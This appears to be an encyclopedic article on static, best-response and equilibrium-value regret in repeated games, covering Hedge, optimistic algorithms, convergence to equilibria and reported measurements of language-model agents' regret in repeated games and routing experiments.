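# Dynamic regret and static regret as measures of learning in repeated games

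## Repeated games and three ways to measure regret

In game theory and online learning (the study of sequential decisions with feedback in between), regret is the payoff that a benchmark would have earned minus the payoff that the player earned. Researchers use it to judge players who learn while repeatedly playing the same game or a series of similar games. Static regret compares the player with the best single strategy in hindsight, played in every round. Dynamic regret lets the benchmark change from round to round, and it has two main versions. Best-response regret uses the payoff from the best reply to what the others did in that round, while equilibrium-value regret uses the payoff that the learner could expect at the equilibrium of that round's game. These two versions can give opposite results for the same play.

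### The game and what the players see

In its simplest form, a game consists of players who each have a finite set of actions and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players choose at the same time. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, call this the stage game. A repeated game is T rounds of the stage game, and T is the horizon. In one of their examples, city traffic, drivers repeatedly pick routes, and the payoff from a route depends on how many others picked it. A driver knows his own options and travel times and little else. For this reason, the theory deals mostly with unknown games, in which a player starts without knowing the payoff function and perhaps without knowing who else is playing.

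A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and its payoff is the expected payoff. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Here $x_t$ is the learner's strategy in round $t$, $y_t$ is the other players' strategies, and $u_t(x,y)$ is the learner's expected payoff, which lies between −1 and 1. The subscript on $u_t$ allows the game to change between rounds. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which the environment picks a new table of payoffs before every round. In a fixed game, $u_t$ is the same function $u$ in every round.

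How well a player can learn depends on the feedback it gets after each round. With full feedback, the learner finds out what each of its actions would have earned against the others' play in that round. With bandit feedback, it finds out only what its chosen action earned. In some settings the learner also observes the opponent's action. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the informed case, and calls it the uninformed case when the learner sees only its reward.

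Papers use these labels slightly differently. In *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023), the learner with "full information" sees a noisy copy of the entire payoff table, and even the bandit learner sees which column the opponent chose.

### Best responses and equilibria

Matching pennies will serve as the example. Two players each show a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Since one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

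A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff when the other players' strategies are fixed. If the column player shows heads with probability 0.6, the row player's best response is to show heads every time, for an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so no mixture can beat the best single action, and at least one best response is always pure.

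A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Matching pennies has none in pure strategies, because whoever loses would rather have shown the other side. Its only equilibrium in mixed strategies is for both players to toss fair coins. Every strategy earns 0 on average against a fair coin, so neither player can gain by changing. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching alone.

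For two-player zero-sum games there is a further fact, which von Neumann proved in 1928. It gives the game a value:

$$v=\max_{x}\min_{y}u(x,y)=\min_{y}\max_{x}u(x,y).$$

On the left, the learner commits to a mixed strategy and the opponent then chooses the response that is worst for the learner. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, the learner gains nothing by moving second when both players can use mixed strategies. An optimal strategy guarantees the learner a payoff of at least $v$ against every opponent, and every Nash equilibrium yields exactly $v$. Mixing is essential in matching pennies, where $v=0$ but a row player who has to commit to one side of the coin can guarantee only −1.

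Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. If two friends want to meet, but one prefers the café and the other the park, meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and each friend's payoff differs between the two. There is then no single equilibrium payoff to compare a learner's payoff with, so measures based on the value are used mainly in two-player zero-sum games.

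How far are given strategies from equilibrium? The equilibrium gap adds up what all the players could gain by each switching alone to a best response. For a combination of strategies $s$, with $s_i$ for player $i$ and $s_{-i}$ for the rest,

$$\mathrm{gap}(s)=\sum_i\Bigl(\max_{s_i'}u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s)\Bigr).$$

Each term is zero or more, and the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the players' actual payoffs cancel, leaving $\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')$, known as the duality gap. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes it as the players' combined loss from not playing best responses. Some authors use the largest single gain instead of the sum, as Etesami (2026) does in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*. With $n$ players the two versions differ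 by a factor of at most $n$, so the choice matters little for most purposes.

There is also a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the players' actions may be correlated. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ that everybody knows and then tells each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed action:

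$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,u_i(a)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the player must decide whether to deviate before hearing its part. If the condition must also hold after the player hears its part, the result is the stricter correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions. Coarse correlated equilibrium matters for regret because its defining inequality, applied to the rounds of a repeated game, compares the player's payoff with that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

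A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that its average per round goes to zero. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear: after 100 rounds it is 10, or 0.1 per round, and after 10,000 rounds it is 100, or 0.01 per round. A regret of $T/20$ is not sublinear, because its average stays at 0.05 per round. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its regret is sublinear whatever the other players do, so the meaning of the term depends on which kind of regret is used.

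### The three formulas

Static regret is

$$R_{\text{static}}(T)=\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Best-response regret is

$$R_{\text{BR}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_{x}u_t(x,y_t)-u_t(x_t,y_t)\Bigr).$$

Equilibrium-value regret, with $v_t$ for the value of the game in round $t$, is

$$R_{\text{EV}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v_t-u_t(x_t,y_t)\bigr).$$

All three measures subtract the learner's actual payoff from a benchmark. Static regret and best-response regret differ only in where the maximum goes. In static regret it is outside the sum, so one strategy is chosen for all rounds, while in best-response regret it is inside, so a strategy is chosen separately for each round. Both hold the opponents' play $y_t$ fixed, as though the opponents would have played the same way whatever the learner did. Regret that accounts for their reactions needs a different definition.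 The benchmark for equilibrium-value regret is the game's equilibrium value, which does not depend on $y_t$.

Best-response regret is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is never negative, but static regret and equilibrium-value regret can be. Suppose that in two rounds of matching pennies the column player shows heads and then tails, and the row player matches both times, earning 2. Playing the same side in both rounds would have earned 0, so static regret is −2. The game's value is 0, so equilibrium-value regret is also −2. Best-response regret is 0. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that equilibrium-value regret goes negative when the opponent plays badly.

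Most papers on games call static regret "external regret", as Tsuchiya (2025) does in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*. Zhang and colleagues call it "individual regret". So do Vyas and Bullins (2026) in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, who reserve "static regret" for the same idea in problems with a single decision-maker. Tsuchiya calls best-response regret "dynamic regret". Maiti and colleagues call equilibrium-value regret "Nash regret", and Ito and colleagues call it "Nash-value regret".

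For games that change over time, Zhang and colleagues introduced the name "dynamic NE-regret" for the absolute value of equilibrium-value regret. The absolute value is a natural way to judge both players together. In a zero-sum game, the column player's value is $-v_t$ and its payoff is $-u_t$, so its equilibrium-value regret is the negative of the row player's, and the two cannot both be positive. Some papers count losses instead of payoffs, which turns every maximum into a minimum and reverses the subtraction.

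### Two names with several meanings

The term "dynamic regret" predates its use for games. In the sense that goes back to Martin Zinkevich's 2003 work on online optimisation, the benchmark can be any sequence of strategies. Zhang and colleagues call this general dynamic regret. If the sequence repeats the best fixed strategy, it becomes static regret. If the sequence consists of the best response in every round, it becomes best-response regret, which they call worst-case dynamic regret.

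No algorithm can keep regret sublinear against all comparator sequences, as Xu and Zhao point out, so researchers restrict either the sequence or the amount by which the payoffs change. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) likewise describes the usual comparator as one with a sublinear budget for variation. When there are finitely many actions, a common restriction caps the number of times the sequence may switch actions, which gives a switch-limited benchmark. A sublinear bound on "dynamic regret" may therefore be much weaker than a sublinear bound on best-response regret.

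"Nash regret" is worse. Besides equilibrium-value regret it has at least two other current meanings, and one of them belongs to the study of equilibrium too. In a potential game a single function, the potential, tracks what any player gains or loses by changing its own strategy; route choice with congestion is the standard case. For such games Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, define Nash regret, here in terms of payoffs where they use costs, as

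$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\Bigl(\max_{s_i'}u_i(s_i',s_{-i}^t)-u_i(s^t)\Bigr),$$

where $s^t$ is the combination of strategies in round $t$. This is the largest gain that any one player could make by deviating, added up over the rounds. It is a version of the cumulative equilibrium gap, and Etesami uses "NE regret" for its average over time. It describes the whole group of players, and it can never be negative. Equilibrium-value regret describes one learner's income. If the potential-game quantity is sublinear, then in some round the players came close to a Nash equilibrium. Nothing of the kind follows from sublinear equilibrium-value regret.

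The remaining meaning comes from work on fairness, where there is no opponent, and shares only John Nash's name with the measures for games. An algorithm gives treatments, for example, to a series of people, and its performance is the geometric mean of their expected rewards, which falls sharply when a few people get very little. In *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025), "Nash regret" is the best available mean reward minus this geometric mean. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) renames that quantity "ensemble Nash regret" and also proposes a "trajectory-wise" version, which takes the geometric mean within each run of the algorithm and then averages over the runs.

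"NE-regret" without the word "dynamic" is also easy to misread. In games that change over time, it usually measures regret against the equilibrium of the summed or averaged game rather than the sum of the round-by-round values. Vyas and Bullins call it static Nash equilibrium regret to distinguish the two.

### Four rounds of matching pennies

Suppose that the row player shows heads, heads, tails, tails while the column player shows heads, tails, tails, heads, and that both then repeat these four rounds. This cycle occurs when each player always plays the best response to the previous round, so the row player copies the column player's last coin and the column player shows the opposite of the row player's last coin.

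| Round | Row | Column | Row's payoff | What row could have gained | What column could have gained | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | H | T | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | T | T | +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | T | H | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The row player earned 0 in total. If it had shown heads every time, it would have matched in rounds 1 and 4 and missed in rounds 2 and 3, for a total of 0. Showing tails every time would also have earned 0, so its static regret is 0 − 0 = 0. The column player also earned 0. Since the row player showed two heads and two tails, either fixed choice would have earned the column player 0, so its static regret is 0 too. If the cycle repeats forever, the row player's static regret is 0 after every round and the column player's never exceeds 2, so static regret stays low whichever round we stop at.

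Both players have an equilibrium-value regret of 0, because the value of the game is 0 in each round and both have earned 0.

The middle of the table shows best-response regret. The loser of each round would have gained 2 by showing the other side, turning −1 into +1. Each player loses two rounds in four, so its best-response regret is 4 over the cycle, or 1 per round on average, and it grows in proportion to T. The equilibrium gap is 2 in every round because one player always loses. The "Nash regret" of this cycle would be 8 under the definition that Dong and colleagues use for potential games, but it is 0 under the definition that Maiti and colleagues use.

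In this example, the players choose their coins outright rather than at random. Two players who toss fair coins might produce the same eight coins, but their best-response regret would be 0, because the formula compares strategies and no strategy gains anything against a fair coin. If the formula used the coins that fell instead of the strategies, even players exactly at equilibrium would have an expected best-response regret of 1 per round, since a player who could see the opponent's coin in advance would win every time. The substitution matters much less for static regret, because the luck of the coins largely averages out over many rounds.

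The cycling players therefore do as well as players at equilibrium when measured by static regret or equilibrium-value regret, but they do badly by best-response regret for as long as they play.

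## Comparing with the best fixed strategy in hindsight

Static regret is the oldest of the three measures. According to *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026), Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage used the idea in statistics, and David Blackwell (1956) and James Hannan (1957) rediscovered it while studying repeated games. Hannan showed that a player can drive its average static regret to zero or below, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell studied games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, and found when a player can steer the average list into a chosen region. If the list contains the player's regret for each action, and the region consists of all lists without a positive entry, steering into the region means having no regret in the long run.

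Always playing the action that would have earned the most so far does not guarantee doing as well as the best fixed action. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a game in which two players each choose L or R. Both earn 0 if their choices differ. If both choose L, the first player earns 1 and the second earns √2, and these payoffs are swapped if both choose R. If both players follow this rule and their first choices differ, they always switch at the same time, so their choices never match and they earn 0 in every round. Each would have earned an average of at least 0.58 per round by sticking to the better of the two actions. A player who shifts gradually from one action to another avoids this problem.

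### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, shifts gradually between actions by keeping a weight for each one. It needs full feedback.

1. Before the first round, give each of the $m$ actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, find out what each action $a$ would have earned, $g_t(a)=u_t(a,y_t)$.
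4. Multiply the weight of each action by $e^{\eta g_t(a)}$, where the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number.

In matching pennies with $\eta=0.1$, the row player starts at 50% heads. If the column player shows heads, the row player's weights become $e^{0.1}$ for heads and $e^{-0.1}$ for tails, and its probability of heads rises to 55%. A second round of heads raises that probability to 60%, and a round of tails would lower it again.

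The proof that Hedge works follows the total weight $W_t$, which starts at $m$. The total grows in each round by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_a x_t(a)\,e^{\eta g_t(a)}\;\le\;e^{\eta u_t(x_t,y_t)+\eta^2/2}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma for payoffs between −1 and 1. It means that the total weight can grow quickly only if the learner is earning a lot. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ rounds gives an upper limit on the final total. The final total is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, which is $e$ to the power of $\eta$ times that action's total payoff. Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

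$$R_{\text{static}}(T)\;\le\;\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

A small step size makes the first term large because the learner takes too long to find the good actions. A large one makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to each round. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$, which gives

$$R_{\text{static}}(T)\le\sqrt{2T\ln m}.$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 215, or about 0.02 per round. With 1,000 actions it is only 372, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. A learner who does not know $T$ can play in blocks of doubling length and reduce the step size at the start of each block, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

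This argument holds however the opponents choose $y_t$, as long as they cannot foresee which action the learner will draw. They may know the algorithm, remember every earlier round and even know the learner's probabilities for the current round.

No algorithm can guarantee static regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ against an arbitrary opponent. In matching pennies, if the opponent tosses a fair coin every round, any learner has an expected payoff of 0. But heads and tails usually don't come up equally often, and playing the more frequent side every round would have earned about $0.8\sqrt T$ on average. The learner's expected static regret is therefore also about $0.8\sqrt T$.

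### Average play and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, static regret is directly connected to the equilibrium gap. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the strategies that the players used over $T$ rounds of a fixed game. Because payoffs are averages over probabilities, a fixed strategy $x$ earns the same in total against $y_1,\dots,y_T$ as it would in $T$ rounds against $\bar y$. The two static regrets are therefore

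$$R_1=T\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\sum_t u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_2=\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)-T\min_y u(\bar x,y).$$

When we add them, the actual payoffs cancel and leave

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

So if both players have sublinear static regret, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. If both use Hedge with ten actions each, the gap falls to 0.01 within about 184,000 rounds. The identity also proves von Neumann's theorem, because the gap is at least the difference between the two sides of his equation, and Hedge drives the gap to zero. The landmark poker programs of the 2010s used this kind of regret minimization.

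In the four-round cycle of matching pennies, for example, each player's average strategy is a fair coin flip, and these averages have a gap of 0, although the gap was 2 in every round.

With more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, the averages of the separate strategies can be misleading. Suppose that the two friends who want to meet alternate between the café and the park. Each goes to the café half the time, but if they tossed separate coins to decide, they would miss each other half the time. What matters is the joint record. Let $\sigma_T$ be the distribution that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and then draws the players' actions from the strategies of that round. A player who follows $\sigma_T$ expects to earn its average payoff. If it commits to a fixed action instead, it expects to earn what that action would have averaged against the others' play. The difference is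 its regret for that action, divided by $T$. The most that any player could gain by committing in advance is therefore

$$\frac1T\max_i R_i(T),$$

where $R_i(T)$ is player $i$'s static regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, uses this exact identity. If every player's static regret is sublinear, the joint record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which game theorists also call the Hannan set. Nash equilibrium would be a stronger result, but computing one is believed to be intractable in general even for two players, as Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) note in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*.

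### Dominated actions and endless cycles

We sometimes learn very little from knowing that play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns more whatever the other players do, so no sensible player would choose it. But Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found a game in which players who use only strictly dominated actions have no static regret.

Two players each choose A, B, A⁻ or B⁻. They earn 1 each if their letters match and 0 if they do not, and anyone who chooses an action with a minus sign loses a small amount ε. A therefore always earns ε more than A⁻, and B always earns ε more than B⁻. Suppose both players choose A⁻ in odd rounds and B⁻ in even rounds, with ε = 0.1. They earn 0.9 in every round. Playing A throughout would have matched only half the time and averaged 0.5. Static regret is therefore −0.4 per round, although each player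 could have earned 0.1 more in every round by dropping the minus sign. Static regret stays negative for any positive ε below one half and reaches 0 at one half.

Players who use Hedge avoid this outcome. Since A earns 0.1 more than A⁻ in every round, the ratio of A's probability to A⁻'s grows by a factor of $e^{0.1\eta}$ per round. With $\eta=0.1$, A is about 22,000 times as likely as A⁻ after 1,000 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove a similar result for a large family of algorithms in two-player games. Low static regret alone would not have ruled out the dominated actions, so it helps to know which algorithm produced it.

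Hedge also cycles. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies Hedge and related algorithms in continuous time, where players adjust at every instant. Total static regret then stays below a constant, which no algorithm can guarantee when play proceeds in separate rounds. But if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often and never settles down.

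We can see why in matching pennies. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of heads. When both use continuous-time Hedge, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. At the equilibrium it is 0.0625. If the players start at $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, it is 0.04, so they can never reach the equilibrium. They circle it, each probability swinging between 0.2 and 0.8, and the equilibrium gap never falls below 0.6. Yet at a learning rate of 1, neither player's total static regret exceeds about 1.6. In separate rounds with a fixed step size, the product can only shrink or stay the same, which tends to move the players further from the equilibrium.

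The exception is a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium in pure strategies, where the continuous-time algorithms do converge to that equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, even the average strategies can keep moving. Lloyd Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in this game, the average strategies of the learners in their family either approach the equilibrium or end up going round a hexagon.

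### How small static regret gets in self-play

The $\sqrt T$ bound allows for the worst possible opponent. In self-play, every player uses a gradual algorithm, and a player's payoffs change only as fast as the others' strategies do. That makes the next round partly predictable. Optimistic Hedge exploits this by counting the most recent round twice:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\eta\Bigl(\sum_{s\le t}g_s(a)+g_t(a)\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

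The extra $g_t(a)$ is a guess that the next round's payoffs will be the same as the last round's.

In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis, Alekh Agarwal, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire proved an inequality for such algorithms that underlies most later work. Roughly, a player's static regret is at most a constant, plus a term for how much its payoffs changed between rounds, minus a term for how much its own strategy changed. A player's payoffs change only when other players change their strategies. If the step size is small, the negative terms can therefore cancel the positive ones when we add the inequality over all players, and the sum of their static regrets stays below a constant.

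In two-player zero-sum games, the sum of the players' regrets is $T$ times the duality gap of their average strategies, so it cannot be negative. This limits how much the strategies can move in total and, when each player has $m$ actions, keeps each player's regret below a bound of order $\log m$ that does not depend on $T$. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that deterministic algorithms can improve on this bound by at most a constant factor, since in some games, even ones with a pure equilibrium, the larger of the two regrets must reach order $\log m$.

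In other games, the sum can be small because one player's regret is very negative, as it was for the players of A⁻ and B⁻, while another's is large and positive. Researchers needed another decade to bound each player's regret separately. In the table, $n$ is the number of players, each with at most $m$ actions, and the bounds leave out constant factors.

| Year | Method | Bound on each player's static regret |
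|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hedge, any opponent | $\sqrt{T\log m}$ |
| 2015 | Optimistic algorithms | $\sqrt n\,\log m\;T^{1/4}$ |
| 2020 | Optimistic Hedge, two players | $(\log m)^{5/6}\,T^{1/6}$ |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | $n\log m\,\log^4 T$ |
| 2022 | Optimistic algorithm with an extra variable | $n\,m\log T$ |
| 2025 | Optimistic Hedge with cautious steps | $n\log^2 m\,\log T$ |
| 2026 | Smoothed higher-order prediction | $n^{21}\log^4 m$ |
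| 2026 | Discounted higher-order prediction | $n^3\log^2 m$ |
| 2026 | Multiplicative optimism | $\sqrt n\,\log m$ |
| 2026 | Optimistic Hedge with adaptive steps | $\sqrt n\,\log m$ |

*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) gives an algorithm that slows a player's learning when its regret becomes very negative, meaning that the player is doing much better than any fixed action would have. This would be an odd choice for a single learner, but in a game it stops one player's success from masking another's regret.

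The bounds in the last four rows do not depend on $T$. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) achieves this by having players extrapolate changes in their payoffs. A player that predicts its payoffs will stay the same has an error equal to their change between rounds. Predicting that the change will continue reduces the error to the change in that change, which is smaller when play is smooth. Repeating this step $n$ times directly can magnify small fluctuations by a factor of up to $2^n$, so Liu and colleagues first smooth the past payoffs with moving averages, which keeps the factor below $e$, about 2.7. They also give each player an extra variable that controls how strongly it reacts. Regret in this enlarged problem cannot be negative, so one player's negative regret cannot offset another's positive regret in the total. Abbadi and colleagues combined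 a similar extra variable with a different predictor.

Soleymani and Piliouras's algorithm tracks how much better each action would have done than the player's actual mixture, and turns these totals into positive weights. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that depends only on how well the action did in the previous round. The proof measures changes in strategy through the square roots of probabilities, so the squared changes of independent players add up. This allows a larger step size and improves the dependence on the number of players.

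Plain Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size also has constant regret. Ha proved this shortly after *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) lowered its regret bound to $\sqrt n\log m\log T$. Ha's proof does not show how the constant depends on the size of the game, and Yuval Dagan and colleagues showed that it can grow exponentially in $n$ times $m$. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, removed this exponential dependence by making each player's steps smaller as its regret moves away from zero in either direction. They use a smoothed version of regret because with ordinary regret the steps can become so small that the player keeps putting probability on bad actions. This raises its regret and shrinks the steps further, and the regret can end up growing in proportion to $T$.

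Constant regret is a great improvement for very long games. The joint record approaches the coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, so ten times the accuracy takes 10 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. But the constants are large. For $n$ players with $m$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Soleymani and Piliouras prove a bound of $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln m)$. With two players and ten actions this is 584, and ordinary Hedge has a better guarantee until about round 300,000. Liu and colleagues did not try to make their exponents small, and with two players their bound contains a factor of $3^{21}$, or about ten billion.

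All the bounds after the first row assume that everyone follows the algorithm, in a fixed game with full feedback. Several of the algorithms also have a fallback guarantee for when opponents do something else. For example, Soleymani and Piliouras's safeguarded version has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log m}$ against arbitrary opponents and behaves exactly like the original in self-play. Constant regret doesn't stop play from cycling, since the continuous-time players of matching pennies also have constant static regret. Optimistic Hedge moves towards the equilibrium in such zero-sum games, though it can be extremely slow.

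### Measurements on language-model agents

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of language models such as GPT-4, which were not programmed to minimize it, in repeated games against copies of themselves. After each round, a model learned what each of its actions would have earned. The prompts did not show it the payoff table or ask it to minimize regret. The researchers ran six standard types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, 20 times each, along with 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games.

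Two tests checked whether static regret was sublinear. One checked whether average regret per round fell more often than it rose, and the other fitted a curve to estimate how fast total regret grew. The regret passed in most cases, and GPT-4's was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms. These tests are only suggestive, because regret could still grow linearly after any finite run. In a longer test, GPT-4o faced 500 rounds of random losses with no other players, using a running summary instead of the full history. Its regret grew roughly like $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.60}$ and $T^{0.52}$ for the two algorithms.

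GPT-4 failed when the researchers chose losses to counter its choices. In one test with two actions, they assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model currently favoured and 0 to the other. A model that puts 70% on its favourite loses 7 per round, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 on average. The tests could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to $T$. Small models that Park and colleagues trained directly to minimize regret kept it sublinear on the sequences on which GPT-4 failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that such training can lead a very small model to a rule much like Hedge, with a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$.

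Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, asked how the description of past rounds affects play. They had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds, and they tested eight formats for the description. Each format used either a full transcript or a summary, gave either payoffs or regrets, and showed either the agent's own choices or everybody's.

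The first network had two routes, each with a cost of 210 plus 10 for every agent on it. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and each has a cost of 300. Averaged over the rounds, about nine agents did take each route in most formats, but with full transcripts only about 15% of the agents were on the quieter route in a typical round. With summaries the figure was about 40%. A herd was moving back and forth between the routes, which the averages don't show. If the herd is 15 agents and the busy route alternates, the average cost is 340, while an agent who had stayed on either route would have averaged little more than 300. Static regret would therefore have been high here as well.

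In the second network, an extra road made a third route the best choice for every driver, though each pays 360 if they all take it. An average of 4.7 of the 18 agents took this route when they were given a full transcript of payoffs and everybody's choices, and 17.7 did when each was given a summary of its own choices and regrets. The average was 13.9 for Hedge players and 14.8 for human subjects in a 2009 experiment. The comparison is a little unfair to Hedge, which had to learn from payoffs within 40 rounds, while the agents' instructions listed the cost of every road. The agents' models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

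Goodyear and colleagues use "regret" to mean the gap between an agent's payoff and the best payoff available to it in that same round, which is a form of best-response regret.

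## Comparing with the best response in every round

Best-response regret compares the learner with a player who replies perfectly to the others in every round. It is never smaller than static regret. In each round the best response to $y_t$ earns at least as much as any fixed strategy, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{x}u_t(x,y_t)\;\ge\;\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x,y_t).$$

Subtracting the learner's payoff from both sides gives $R_{\text{BR}}(T)\ge R_{\text{static}}(T)$. The two are equal when a single strategy is a best response in every round, for example against an opponent who never changes strategy. Otherwise, the difference is what the perfect player gains by switching strategies between rounds. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies, best-response regret is 4 and static regret is 0, so this gain accounts for all of the best-response regret.

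An algorithm with sublinear best-response regret therefore also has sublinear static regret, and any lower bound on static regret applies to best-response regret too.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee it

Against an arbitrary opponent, no algorithm can keep best-response regret sublinear. Suppose the learner has two actions, each paying 0 or 1. In every round, the learner plays at least one of them with probability at most one half. An opponent who knows the algorithm can identify that action and make it pay 1 and the other 0. The learner's expected payoff is then at most 0.5 while the best response earns 1, so expected regret grows by at least 0.5 in every round. In matching pennies, where payoffs are 1 and −1, the column player can raise the row player's expected regret by at least 1 per round by showing whichever side the row player is less likely to show.

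The opponent can cause large best-response regret without knowing the algorithm. If the column player tosses a fair coin for each round before the game starts, then plays the results in order, every row player expects to earn 0 per round, while the best reply to each coin earns 1. The expected best-response regret is $T$, so for any given algorithm, some fixed sequence of coins gives an expected regret of at least $T$. Hedge's static regret against the same sequence is at most 118 after 10,000 rounds.

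Playing the equilibrium does not keep best-response regret low either. A row player who always tosses a fair coin earns 0 on average against a column player who always shows heads, and could have earned 1 per round by showing heads too. Its best-response regret and static regret are both $T$, because heads was the best reply throughout, although its equilibrium-value regret is 0. Tossing a fair coin avoids losing on average but never exploits a weak opponent. Hedge would have done much better. Since the best reply never changes, its best-response regret equals its static regret, which is at most 118 after 10,000 rounds.

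Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, call sublinear best-response regret "clearly hopeless" against a true adversary. To get a positive result, we have to restrict either the benchmark, for instance by capping how often it can switch actions, or the opponents. The rest of this section restricts the opponents, mostly by assuming self-play.

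### The regrets add up to the equilibrium gaps

In self-play there is an exact connection between best-response regret and equilibrium. The equilibrium gap of a round adds up what each player could have gained in that round. A player's best-response regret adds up what that one player could have gained in each round. Summing over all players and all rounds therefore gives the same total either way:

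$$\sum_i R_{\text{BR},i}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i\Bigl(\max_{s_i'}u_i(s_i',s_{-i}^t)-u_i(s^t)\Bigr)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{gap}(s^t).$$

This equality holds in any game with any number of players. In the matching pennies cycle, the two players' regrets of 4 each add up to the total gap of 8. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) proves it for two-player zero-sum games, where each round's gap is the duality gap.

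In those games the two players' static regrets add up to $T$ times the gap of their average strategies, while their best-response regrets add up to the sum of the gaps of the strategies they play in each round. Players who circle around an equilibrium can therefore have small static regret, but every round adds to their best-response regret.

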